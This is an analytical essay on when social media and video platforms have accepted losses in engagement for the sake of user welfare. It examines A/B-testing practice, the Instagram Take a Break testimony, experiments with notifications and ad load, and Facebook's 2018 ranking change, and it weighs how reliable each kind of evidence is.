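# When platforms gave up engagement for user welfare, and what competition did to those decisions

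## What counts as giving up engagement, and how anyone can know

Companies that run social networks, video services and chatbots closely measure how much people use their products, and most of their product changes aim to raise that use. Occasionally a company makes a change that it expects to lower use and says it did so for its users' good. It might hide the number of likes under a photograph, limit how often people can forward a message, or withdraw a chatbot that flatters too much. How far the public can rely on companies to restrain themselves depends partly on how often they make such changes and whether the changes last when rivals do not follow. This is hard to judge because the companies hold most of the evidence and a fall in use can be mistaken for a sacrifice.

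### Engagement, retention and welfare

Engagement is how much users click, like, share and message on a service, and how long they spend there. Retention is whether users come back, and companies usually count it as daily or monthly active users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes retention as measuring "the active choice to use the platform". User welfare is how well off people are by their own considered judgment, or by measures of health and safety. Welfare can move in the opposite direction from both engagement and retention.

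Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips at a party to explain the gap between engagement and what users want. A guest eats nearly all the chips without quite meaning to. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad. A platform that sees only clicks and minutes similarly can't tell whether users want more of what they consume.

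In their model, a user with two "selves", one considered and one impulsive, goes through a stream of items. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q, and once it wants to stop, it gains nothing from further items. The impulsive self is drawn in by each item with probability p, and the user then moves to the next item even if the considered self wants to stop. An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted and p/(1 − p) that the user did not.

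In an invented example with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a session has ten wanted items and one unwanted. If a wanted item is worth 2 and every item costs 1 in time, the session is worth 20 − 11 = 9. If the platform then finds more compulsive material and p rises to 0.9, sessions grow from 11 items to 19, and their worth drops to 1. The platform could also have reached 19 items with better material, 18 of them wanted, and the session would then be worth 17. An experiment that records only session length would show the same result for both. If p rises further, to 0.95, the session's worth becomes negative and the user quits, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

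In this model the considered self decides whether to open the app at all, so a user who returns must be getting something out of it. Retention is therefore better evidence of welfare than minutes are, but it is still weak, because users return whether their visits are worth 1 or 17. Real people also open apps out of habit. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes the stronger objection that platforms treat retention as a stand-in for satisfaction even though pursuing it can worsen addiction and weaken relationships. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, holds that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but even it avoids precise claims about welfare.

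### From an experiment to a launch

Companies measure how a product change affects use by running A/B tests, which give the changed product to randomly chosen users and compare them with users of the unchanged one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the practices of 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 such tests a year. Most tests last two weeks or less.

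*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify turns test results into a decision. A team names in advance the success metrics it hopes to raise, such as minutes of music played, and the guardrail metrics that must not fall by more than a set margin, such as podcast minutes. If the margin is 1%, the change passes only when the data rule out a fall of 1% or more. Spotify also checks all of these metrics, and others such as the share of users whose app crashes, for outright deterioration, and it checks that the experiment itself ran properly. It then uses a fixed rule to turn the results into a "shipping recommendation".

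Under such a rule, if time spent is a protected metric, a team that wants to help users spend less time on a service starts with a recommendation against its own idea. To launch it, somebody has to overrule that recommendation. This is possible, since Sigerson and colleagues found that measured effects are only one input to launch decisions, but it can be uncomfortable. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, told a California jury in August 2026 that if a safety feature caused large declines, "multiple levels of leadership" would have to report and explain them (MLex, 2026).

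Short tests also understate effects on retention. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds smoothly, a two-week test measures between a quarter and a third of the final effect. Companies therefore sometimes keep a holdout, a random group of users who do not get a change for months or years, to measure its long-run effect.

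People often say that a platform "maximises engagement". Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which that could be true.

| Level of objective | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Targets for the whole firm or a team | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see posts that break the rules |
| Team goal | Six to twelve months of work, compared with a holdout | Change in views, daily users or content quality |
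| Launch metric | Whether one change ships, usually after one or two weeks | Change in clicks, views or content quality |
| Ranking weight | Which posts a user sees first | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A company can lower the weight on predicted clicks, see clicks fall in the launch test, and still be pursuing the same goal as before. Cunningham (2023), a former platform economist, says in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and daily users now for more later. Teams get engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Writing in Lawfare, other people with long industry experience also reject the idea that firms optimise for engagement alone.

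These accounts come from insiders, who may describe their own trade too favorably. But anyone can check one part of Cunningham's case, which is that most listed platforms report only one non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users. Cunningham knew of none that reported total engagement. Platforms will also give up a little retention for engagement, because one user's comments make the service livelier for everyone else. Still, a fall in clicks alone is poor evidence of sacrifice, and some early losses later reverse. A lasting fall in daily users that the company expected is much better evidence.

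### Telling a real sacrifice from an apparent one

An accepted loss is a measured or forecast fall in a usage metric that a firm knowingly took for a stated welfare goal. Five questions settle how close a change comes to that:

- Did anyone measure a loss, or forecast one?
- Did the people who made the decision know about it?
- Did the company give its users' welfare as the reason?
- Did the change ship to everyone, or only to users who went looking for it?
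- Did it last?

The question about reasons covers only the stated reason, because motives are mostly impossible to know. Cunningham describes platforms that give up daily users and money to show less nudity, abuse and hate speech. They act partly from a sense of moral duty and partly because of advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press, and even people inside the company often can't tell how much each matters. The stated reason may be chosen for convenience, since Cunningham notes that platforms like to justify such rules by appealing to what users want.

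Whether a change reaches people depends largely on the default, the setting a user has unless someone changes it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021 on hiding like counts. When users had to turn the option on, 0.72% did. When the company turned it on for them, 35% left it on. An optional tool can therefore cost a company almost nothing in engagement, because almost nobody takes it up. (The same figures are awkward for anyone who thinks that defaults settle the matter, since about two-thirds of users went to the trouble of bringing their like counts back.)

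Take a Break, an Instagram feature that suggests a pause after a long stretch of scrolling, failed on this point for almost three years. When Instagram launched it in December 2021, teenagers had to switch it on themselves. Volichenko testified that the wellbeing team asked to make it the default, at least for the youngest users when they joined, and that leadership refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). If that is right, the company expected the change to hurt its core metrics, knew it was meant to help users, and chose not to accept the loss. Instagram made the feature the default for teenagers in September 2024, after dozens of states had sued.

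### What each kind of evidence is good for

Sources give very different figures for the same feature. Mosseri (2021), the head of Instagram, announced Take a Break in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* and wrote that more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on kept it on. An internal document that the states showed the jury put the share of teenagers who used it at one point at 1.8%, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Volichenko's figure was lower still, about 0.2%, partly because his team counted only teenagers who turned the reminder on and then took the break.

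None of these numbers is false, but companies choose which results to publish. A company post is most likely to mislead through its choice of denominator or by leaving out experiments that went badly. Such posts tend to make a measure look more effective, and the company more generous, than they were. Company research papers have a milder version of the same weakness. They usually explain their methods, which a reader can check, but the company still decides which experiments to publish.

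The figures in earnings statements are more reliable, because a listed company risks legal penalties for false ones. But they are totals, so outsiders can't separate the effect of one product change from ordinary growth, seasonal changes or a competitor's launch. An executive with a disappointing number also has good reason to call the fall deliberate. These are reasons for caution about Facebook's 2018 announcement of a drop in time spent, a rare case of a company volunteering such a figure.

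Court exhibits and sworn testimony tend to make platforms look worse, because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which documents to present and favor damaging ones. Mosseri complained on the stand of lawyers and reporters "taking small bits from much larger documents", and the complaint has some merit. This evidence is still valuable because the other side can respond. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* (2026) reported that Volichenko agreed under cross-examination that his tiny percentage still came to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. When Meta's lawyer asked whether a communication about the tool had been a sham, he called it accurate and said that the goal had been reached, though he had not thought the goal ambitious enough. Mosseri explained the low uptake differently, saying "Most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post. The like-count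 figures suggest that inertia explains much of it, though they concern a different feature.

A plaintiffs' brief selects evidence for its own side and leaves out the company's response. The *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by school districts suing Meta and other platforms, builds its argument from quotations. The Meta documents it quotes were not public when the press first covered the filing, and a Meta spokesman objected to "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) noted. A quotation in a brief can show that somebody at the company wrote the words, but it seldom shows what the company decided or why.

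Leaked files come with more of their context. The largest set is FBarchive, which The Journalist's Resource describes as roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 internal Facebook documents dating from 2016 onwards. They come from Frances Haugen, a product manager who, according to New America, photographed documents on a phone before going to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. The collection was therefore shaped by the choices of one employee who was critical of the company. It also includes many analyses by individual researchers, whose recommendations are easy to mistake for company policy.

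Neither companies nor litigants select the evidence from outside experiments, but the researchers have to work without the platform's own systems. Cunningham discusses one such experiment, in which academics asked volunteers to install a custom browser that filtered out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content. They estimated that people then consumed 20% less content overall. Cunningham thought the result was odd because the effect was far larger than the amount removed, and was not persuaded that uneven dropout could be ruled out. Even a flawless outside experiment can show only how much engagement a change would lose, not whether executives knew about the loss and accepted it.

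Every kind of experiment, whether run inside or outside a platform, measures lost engagement better than the benefit to users. Large platforms can detect a change of half a per cent in viewing time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, broad measures of wellbeing typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months of a changed ranking, which is too little for most tests to detect. They warn that this doesn't prove there is no effect, because the experiments miss effects on people who post, and a 1% average change may conceal a 10% change for a tenth of users. Still, people in a launch meeting have a figure for the lost engagement and often lack one for the benefit.

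### Why the public record is a biased sample

A single large company runs tens of thousands of experiments a year, but the public knows of perhaps a few dozen relevant decisions in total, and these are not a random sample. Companies announce the sacrifices that make them look good. Proposals that a manager turned down become public only if someone leaks them or sues. Because Meta has had the biggest leak and some of the biggest lawsuits, it accounts for far more of the known refusals than its share of the industry would suggest. Rivals with fewer known refusals may have behaved better, or may only have kept their internal documents private.

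The long experiments are also a selected sample. Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams usually end ordinary tests early when the effect is very large in either direction, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Sigerson's participants thought that losses that turn into gains are rare, and that the published literature overstates them because they make better stories.

Some evidence may never be created. In their filings, the school districts allege that Meta called off a 2020 study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious (Carrier Management, 2025). Volichenko testified that Instagram staff routinely marked sensitive documents as privileged legal communications; Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong. Jurors also heard about messages in which product designers discussed legal advice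 to limit the data in a presentation for Mosseri to reduce his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he had not known about the messages. If companies limit what executives see with any regularity, it becomes harder to tell whether decision-makers knew of a loss, because staff will have deliberately kept it from them.

Meta and the states settled soon after this testimony, subject to the court's approval, so a judge will probably never rule on most of the exhibits. According to the California Attorney General's announcement, the settlement does provide for an independent auditor. Tech Policy Press reports that the auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general.

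## Losses that pay for themselves: notifications, clickbait and advertising

Phone notifications bring people into an app as soon as they arrive, so a company that sends fewer should expect fewer visits. Facebook saw visits fall when it sent some users only a few notifications, picked for relevance. Its data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would come back in time, and they kept the experiment running for a year. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), which reproduces part of their account, describes an initial loss that shrank "little by little". After a year, the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues cite the same result but don't give the size of the fall or the gain, so it's unclear when the extra use made up for the early loss.

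### Why use can fall first and rise later

Engagement drops quickly because a notification that never arrives can't bring anyone back. The gain is slower because users have to learn that the remaining notifications are useful. For example, someone who stopped looking at twenty trivial alerts a day needs time to learn that the two they now get are worth opening. Facebook's team also found that with less disruption, people opened the app more of their own accord. In the potato-chip model, this is the considered self gradually revising its opinion of what a visit is worth.

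Users can also lose trust in a service over time. Microsoft once deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, less relevant results. Those users put more effort into refining their searches, which a short test could easily record as higher engagement, but they "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently", according to a study that Sigerson and colleagues quote.

Some cuts in notifications do not reduce engagement, even at first. Instagram used to send many of its daily digests, which list new stories from friends, to people who would have seen the stories anyway. In an experiment, Meta dropped half of the digests at random and used the results to predict how much each one would change the recipient's chance of being active. It then sent only the digests it predicted would make a difference. Instagram sent substantially fewer digests, and engagement did not decline.

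Other cuts would probably reduce engagement permanently. Sigerson and colleagues mention a Pinterest experiment on badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something new is waiting. Badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. If removing badges reverses those effects, a short test would greatly overstate the long-term loss of daily users, but some of the loss would be permanent.

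### How long payback takes

A simple formula describes an effect that moves steadily from a first value to a final one:

d(t) = L + (S − L)exp(−t/k)

Here d(t) is the effect on daily use at time t, S is the initial effect, L is the final one, and k is the time after which about 37% of the gap between S and L remains. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that curves of this kind fit changes in Google users' willingness to click on ads reasonably well. Applying the formula to notifications or ranking is an assumption.

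Suppose a change lowers use by 0.5% at first and eventually raises it by 0.3%, with k equal to one month. The daily effect reaches zero when exp(−t) = 0.3/0.8, which is after about one month. By then the company has a month of losses to make up. The running total after T months is

LT + (S − L)k(1 − exp(−T/k))

and it returns to zero after about 2.4 months. The table compares this invented change with three others that begin with the same loss. The third column shows the average effect that a two-week test would find.

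| Final effect (L) | Speed (k) | Two-week test | Daily effect turns positive | Total loss repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3% | 1 month | −0.34% | 1.0 months | 2.4 months |
| +0.3% | 6 months | −0.47% | 5.9 months | 14.6 months |
| +0.05% | 1 month | −0.39% | 2.4 months | 11 months |
| −0.1% | 1 month | −0.42% | never | never |

Few tests could distinguish the changes in the last two rows, because their two-week results differ by only 0.03 percentage points. Yet one makes up its loss within a year, while the other loses users permanently. The time needed to make up a loss is also sensitive to k. If half the effect takes a month to appear, as with ranking changes on social media, k is about 1.4 months and the change in the first row takes 3.5 months to make up its loss.

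### Clickbait and tabloid videos

Facebook's ranking formula includes quality terms, which are scores that push down kinds of posts the company considers poor. In an experiment called the minimal integrity holdout, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms. After one month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, according to a 2019 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Switching off the terms aimed at clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest impact. After two years, the group was less active than other users.

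The quality terms looked like a sacrifice of engagement for users' sake after a month, but like good business after two years. The two-year finding is less well documented. It comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give its size. Facebook presumably kept changing its feed during those two years, so part of the eventual gap may come from improvements made after the experiment began. Sigerson and colleagues describe this as a common difficulty with long experiments.

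YouTube had a similar experience when it began demoting videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, which it had noticed on homepages in 2015. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from Cristos Goodrow, who helped build YouTube's recommendation system, as quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

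Goodrow gave a different account in a 2021 post for YouTube, after the company had also limited borderline videos in 2019. He wrote that demoting tabloid-type videos had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and did not mention an early fall. The two accounts are consistent if 0.5% was the gain at the end of that period. If it was the average, watch time must have run almost 0.9% above normal for the last eight weeks to offset the first three, which seems high. Goodrow was arguing that such videos don't help engagement, and the early loss would have made that argument harder to make.

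### From clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube's best-known change of direction, in 2012, worked differently from these cases, though it is often grouped with them. The site had been recommending videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that it would favor videos that "keep viewers entertained". Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post that views immediately dropped by 20%, and BW Businessworld reports that he recalled the switch as a scary moment. The fall was also visible outside the company. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* cites figures from the measurement firm comScore that put YouTube's share of online video views at 33.2% in September 2012, the lowest in more than three years.

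But the time people spent watching rose at once. YouTube told video makers in August 2012 that the results were "primarily less clicking, more watching". It said it wanted happier viewers, but also to compete with television for people's time and create more opportunities for revenue. In 2015, Business Insider reported that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. Cunningham and colleagues say retention also rose in the long run, but the post they cite, by Goodrow, contains no retention figure. YouTube took a large loss on its old measure of success, but it did not have to wait through a period of lower watch time, its new measure.

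More watch time was not clearly better for viewers, either. Critics inside and outside the company said the new goal rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, according to Fortune (2019). Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and described another measure, "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in surveys. Few viewers answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how the rest would rate the videos.

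In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues reported that several platforms had found links between survey-based ranking and long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for these links. Meta has since published some. In January 2026, it described a ranking model for its short-video feed, Facebook Reels. The model was trained on users' answers to a question about how well a video matched their interests. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, used a survey that asks whether people intend to come back for similar content. Ranking by predicted answers to that survey improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test.

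These results are encouraging, and they involved no reported loss at any stage. They show that a feed built on clicks and time spent can be changed in ways that both satisfy users more and benefit the company. The evidence on welfare is thinner. Users might well agree that a feed matches their interests even if they wish they spent less time on it, and asking whether they intend to return measures something very close to what Meta wants anyway.

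### Fewer advertisements

A company that shows fewer ads loses revenue immediately. Any return comes later, from people who use the service more or give more attention to the remaining ads.

Google's search team wanted to know whether poor ads teach people to ignore all ads, an effect it called ads blindness. Hohnhold and colleagues showed one group of users a changed set of ads for about three months. Each day they also showed the changed ads to a new random group who had previously seen the ordinary ones. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so any difference in how often they clicked had to come from what the long-term group had learned.

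Hohnhold and colleagues found that people become more willing to click on ads after seeing good ones and less willing after seeing bad ones. Over two years Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and they report that both users and the business benefited. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) suggests more cautiously that similar cuts elsewhere on the internet could be neutral or even good for business in the long run.

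The largest public experiment on the question gives less reason for optimism. From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many audio ads its mobile listeners heard. Goli, Huang and colleagues analyzed the results for almost 35 million people in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, to different combinations of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. It could not always fill the slots, so the group with the fewest scheduled ads heard about 2.7 an hour and the group with the most heard about 5.

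By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.08%. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether, and only about 18% came from less listening on the days they tuned in. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and a one-month test would have found only a third of it. A later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, found that listening again took more than a year to settle, while subscription sales settled in under six months. Because more ads push some listeners to pay for the ad-free version, a six-month test of a heavier ad load could mislead a company by capturing nearly all the new subscriptions but only part of the lost listening.

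Still, even the full long-run effect at Pandora is small. Ordinary listeners heard about 3.6 ads an hour. Taking one away would have removed 28% of the ads in each hour and increased listening by about 2%, leaving Pandora with roughly 26% fewer ads to sell and fewer subscribers. Unless advertisers paid much more for the remaining slots, that would be a lasting loss of revenue. (Goli and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the results meant for company policy.)

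Facebook users seem similarly tolerant of ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 people to install a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of the ads increased time on the site by only 6%. People who agree to install such a tool may not be typical, but the extra time would have to be very valuable to make up for losing four-fifths of the ads. Google's result probably differs because searchers choose whether to click, so each bad ad makes later ones less valuable, whereas Pandora listeners hear the ads regardless.

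### How often losses reverse

Most participants in the 2026 workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues believed that cases like those above are unusual. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But the workshop participants named three areas where reversals are more likely: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, which cover most of the examples here; games that squeeze players for money until they quit; and some pricing experiments.

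Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) provide the most systematic evidence in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of data from 200 Netflix tests of recommendation algorithms, covering 1,098 variants, to predict the average effect over 63 days. The predictions led to the same decision as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, and never to launching a variant that the 63-day results showed to be significantly harmful.

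This is good evidence that two weeks are enough for most decisions, but weaker evidence that slow recoveries are rare. About 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so someone who always answered "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The two-week method found only 65% of the variants that deserved a launch after two months. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement between the two more likely. Two months is also short compared with Facebook's notification test, which took a year. The hypothetical change in the first row of the table needs 2.4 months to make up its loss, so its average would still be slightly negative on day 63.

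Early stopping may also hide some reversals. Sigerson and colleagues note that it is especially common when results look obviously bad, so an initial loss has less chance to reverse than an initial gain does. The workshop's participants may well be right that reversals are rare, but according to the paper, systematic public evidence is scarce. A company that sees a loss after two weeks should usually believe it, but be more doubtful when the change improves quality or removes an annoyance.

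### Investment or sacrifice

An early loss is an investment if the company expects the change to eventually bring it more of what it wants, such as loyal users or revenue. It is a sacrifice if the company expects to end up with less and goes ahead anyway. The distinction depends on what the company expected at the time, because forecasts can be wrong. Facebook's notification test was an investment based on a hunch, and Google's cut in mobile ads was one based on evidence. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos is harder to classify. If its managers saw that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and kept the change without expecting a recovery, they were willing to make a sacrifice, even though the loss was later recovered.

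An investment is weak evidence of how far a company would restrain itself for its users, since a purely selfish company would make it too. But users benefit because a change that raises retention doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill to survive the next budget or chief executive.

The loss can be small. In the table, the cumulative loss peaks at about 0.2% of one month's use in the first row and about 1.2% in the second. Evidence of a lasting gain is harder to get. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or longer, but these are costly to maintain and keep a better product from some users while they run. Small gains are especially hard to confirm because the number of users a test needs grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting a lasting gain of 0.05% takes about a hundred times as many users as detecting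 one of 0.5%.

Someone also has to defend the change while its early results are bad. Because team goals are set for a year at most, a team that made the change in the second row would miss its targets before the change made up for its loss. To get around this, Google used its long studies to build a model that predicts long-run effects from short-run measures, and then judged ordinary tests by the prediction. Teams could then consider long-run effects without waiting months each time.

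Such models don't transfer well to other kinds of product change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that one built from notification experiments could badly mislead a team working on ranking. Staff can also game them. If activity on day seven has predicted activity on day sixty, a team can raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but activity on day sixty may not rise. A company without relevant long experiments of its own has to rely on a hunch, as Facebook's data scientists did, and stick with it for months while rivals and investors focus on the current quarter.

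## Facebook's loss of 50 million hours a day

On January 31, 2018, Facebook told investors in a quarterly report that its recent changes had cut the time people spent on its service by about 50 million hours a day. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a loss the company had accepted in order to treat users better. Internal documents that leaked in 2021 complicate that account, partly because the company made two different changes that winter.

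### Two changes and one number

In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook changed its video recommendations to show people fewer viral videos, and made other "quality" changes that it did not describe. On January 11, 2018, it announced a larger change to how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open Facebook. The feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends in the comments, over videos and articles that people consume alone. Zuckerberg warned that he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

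Facebook (2018) linked the lost hours to changes it had made by the end of 2017, and on the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* Zuckerberg put the loss at roughly 5% of time spent in the fourth quarter. The loss therefore came from the video and quality changes, not the January ranking, which had barely begun when the company reported its results. An NPR report carried by WGBH made this clear, but *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) attributed the loss to the new ranking. Zuckerberg later blurred the distinction too, in an October 2021 note to employees published as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*. He said the meaningful-interactions change showed people fewer viral videos, and that the company had made it knowing they would spend less time on Facebook.

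A loss of 50 million hours a day works out to a little more than two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. If that was 5% of the total, they had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, or about 43 minutes each.

The 5% was an estimate of how much the changes had reduced time spent, not a fall from one quarter to the next. Total time could have dropped by less, or grown, because Facebook had 14% more daily users than a year earlier. The company did not explain how it made the estimate, though A/B tests would have been the obvious way. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook Time Spent Falls, Daily Users Decline In North America* (2018), an investor asked how Facebook could be sure that its changes were responsible, and Zuckerberg mostly avoided the question.

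Nieman Lab noted at the time that the measurement firms Nielsen and comScore had already found Americans spending fewer minutes on the site, and it quoted an analyst who thought the company might be reacting to that decline. But both explanations could be true, since use could have been falling in the United States anyway and the video changes could have reduced use by another 5%.

### A cheap loss

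Facebook also lost daily users in the United States and Canada for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said the drop was 700,000, or about 0.4%, and that the quality changes had contributed to it. This loss is more telling than the lost minutes, since platforms guard their daily users far more closely, but it is less clear that Facebook had agreed to it in advance. Wehner would not say which changes caused the drop, and he did not expect it to continue. Worldwide, daily users rose during the quarter from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion.

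Facebook's shares fell by as much as 5.2% in after-hours trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook user growth slows, and people are spending less time*. They recovered as executives told analysts that the changes would do little harm to revenue. Later that night the shares were up 1.4%, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*.

Higher advertising prices explain much of the calm. The average price of an ad was 43% higher than a year earlier, while the number of ads shown had grown by only 4%. Together, these increases produced the 48% growth in advertising revenue. Wehner attributed the higher prices to better targeting and ad formats, so the video changes probably had little to do with them. But because revenue was growing almost entirely through prices, Facebook could lose some viewing time without much effect on that growth.

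The minutes Facebook lost were also among its least profitable. Wehner said that passive video earned less per minute, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, explained that people who look through many posts from friends give Facebook more chances to show an ad. If advertising revenue had fallen in proportion to time, the changes would have cost about $670 million in the quarter. The real cost was probably much lower, and even $670 million is small compared with the year's growth in quarterly advertising revenue, which was $4.15 billion. Sandberg said the company was not making the changes to help or hurt revenue, but that the effect was "certainly not clearly negative".

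### How the new ranking scored a post

Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like in the January ranking, according to an internal note from December 2017 described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting that feedback. The weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what kept them posting.

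| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

These figures come from Metz. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the same leak, gives the same values except for an RSVP, which it puts at 30 points. A comment was substantial if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a measure of how close the two people were, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A short comment from a stranger was therefore worth nine points.

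The ranking system predicted the interactions each post would produce, scored the post on them, and moved high-scoring posts up the feed. A like counted for 1 point and a substantial comment for 30. In an invented example that ignores the closeness multipliers, a holiday photograph has a 20% chance of getting a like and a 0.5% chance of getting a substantial comment, so its expected score is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post about immigration has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a substantial comment, so its expected score is 0.02 + 0.9 = 0.92. The immigration post ranks higher although a tenth as many people like it, and its score is the same whether the comments are friendly or furious.

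The real system was much more complicated. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook could take more than 10,000 signals into account. One component, "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), gave a post extra credit in the ranking of someone's feed if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it.

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, told publishers and businesses to expect less traffic but said that those whose posts started conversations would lose less. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Publishers that wanted to keep their audience now had a strong reason to post things people would argue about.

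### Why Facebook did it

Zuckerberg's stated reason was well-being. He told investors that using social media to connect with people was associated with happiness and health, while passively watching videos or reading articles might not be. Facebook's researchers had acknowledged in December 2017 that too much passive scrolling could be harmful. As Zuckerberg described it, this research was about correlations, and happier people may just talk to their friends more. It was a reasonable basis for an experiment, but it did not prove that rewarding comments would make anyone happier.

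The company was also under heavy criticism. Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election had reached an estimated 150 million Americans on Facebook and Instagram, and politicians and journalists were asking whether social media was bad for democracy. Eli Pariser, who had talked to Facebook officials about polarization, remembered a "soul-searching period after 2016" that seemed sincere. He told The Wall Street Journal, for *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), that the mood began to change after March 2018, when Facebook disclosed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The criticism helps explain why Facebook acted when it did, but not why it chose this formula, since giving points for comments does nothing to stop foreign propaganda.

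The leaked files point to another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. According to Hagey and Horwitz, staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. One data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem. If so, cutting viral video was also in Facebook's interest. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

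This worry explains the January ranking better than the other motives do. The new metric counted the activities that were in decline, and staff set its weights partly by their effect on posting. Some analysts had guessed this from the earnings figures alone. The concern for well-being could still have been sincere, since executives may well have believed that conversation was good for both users and Facebook.

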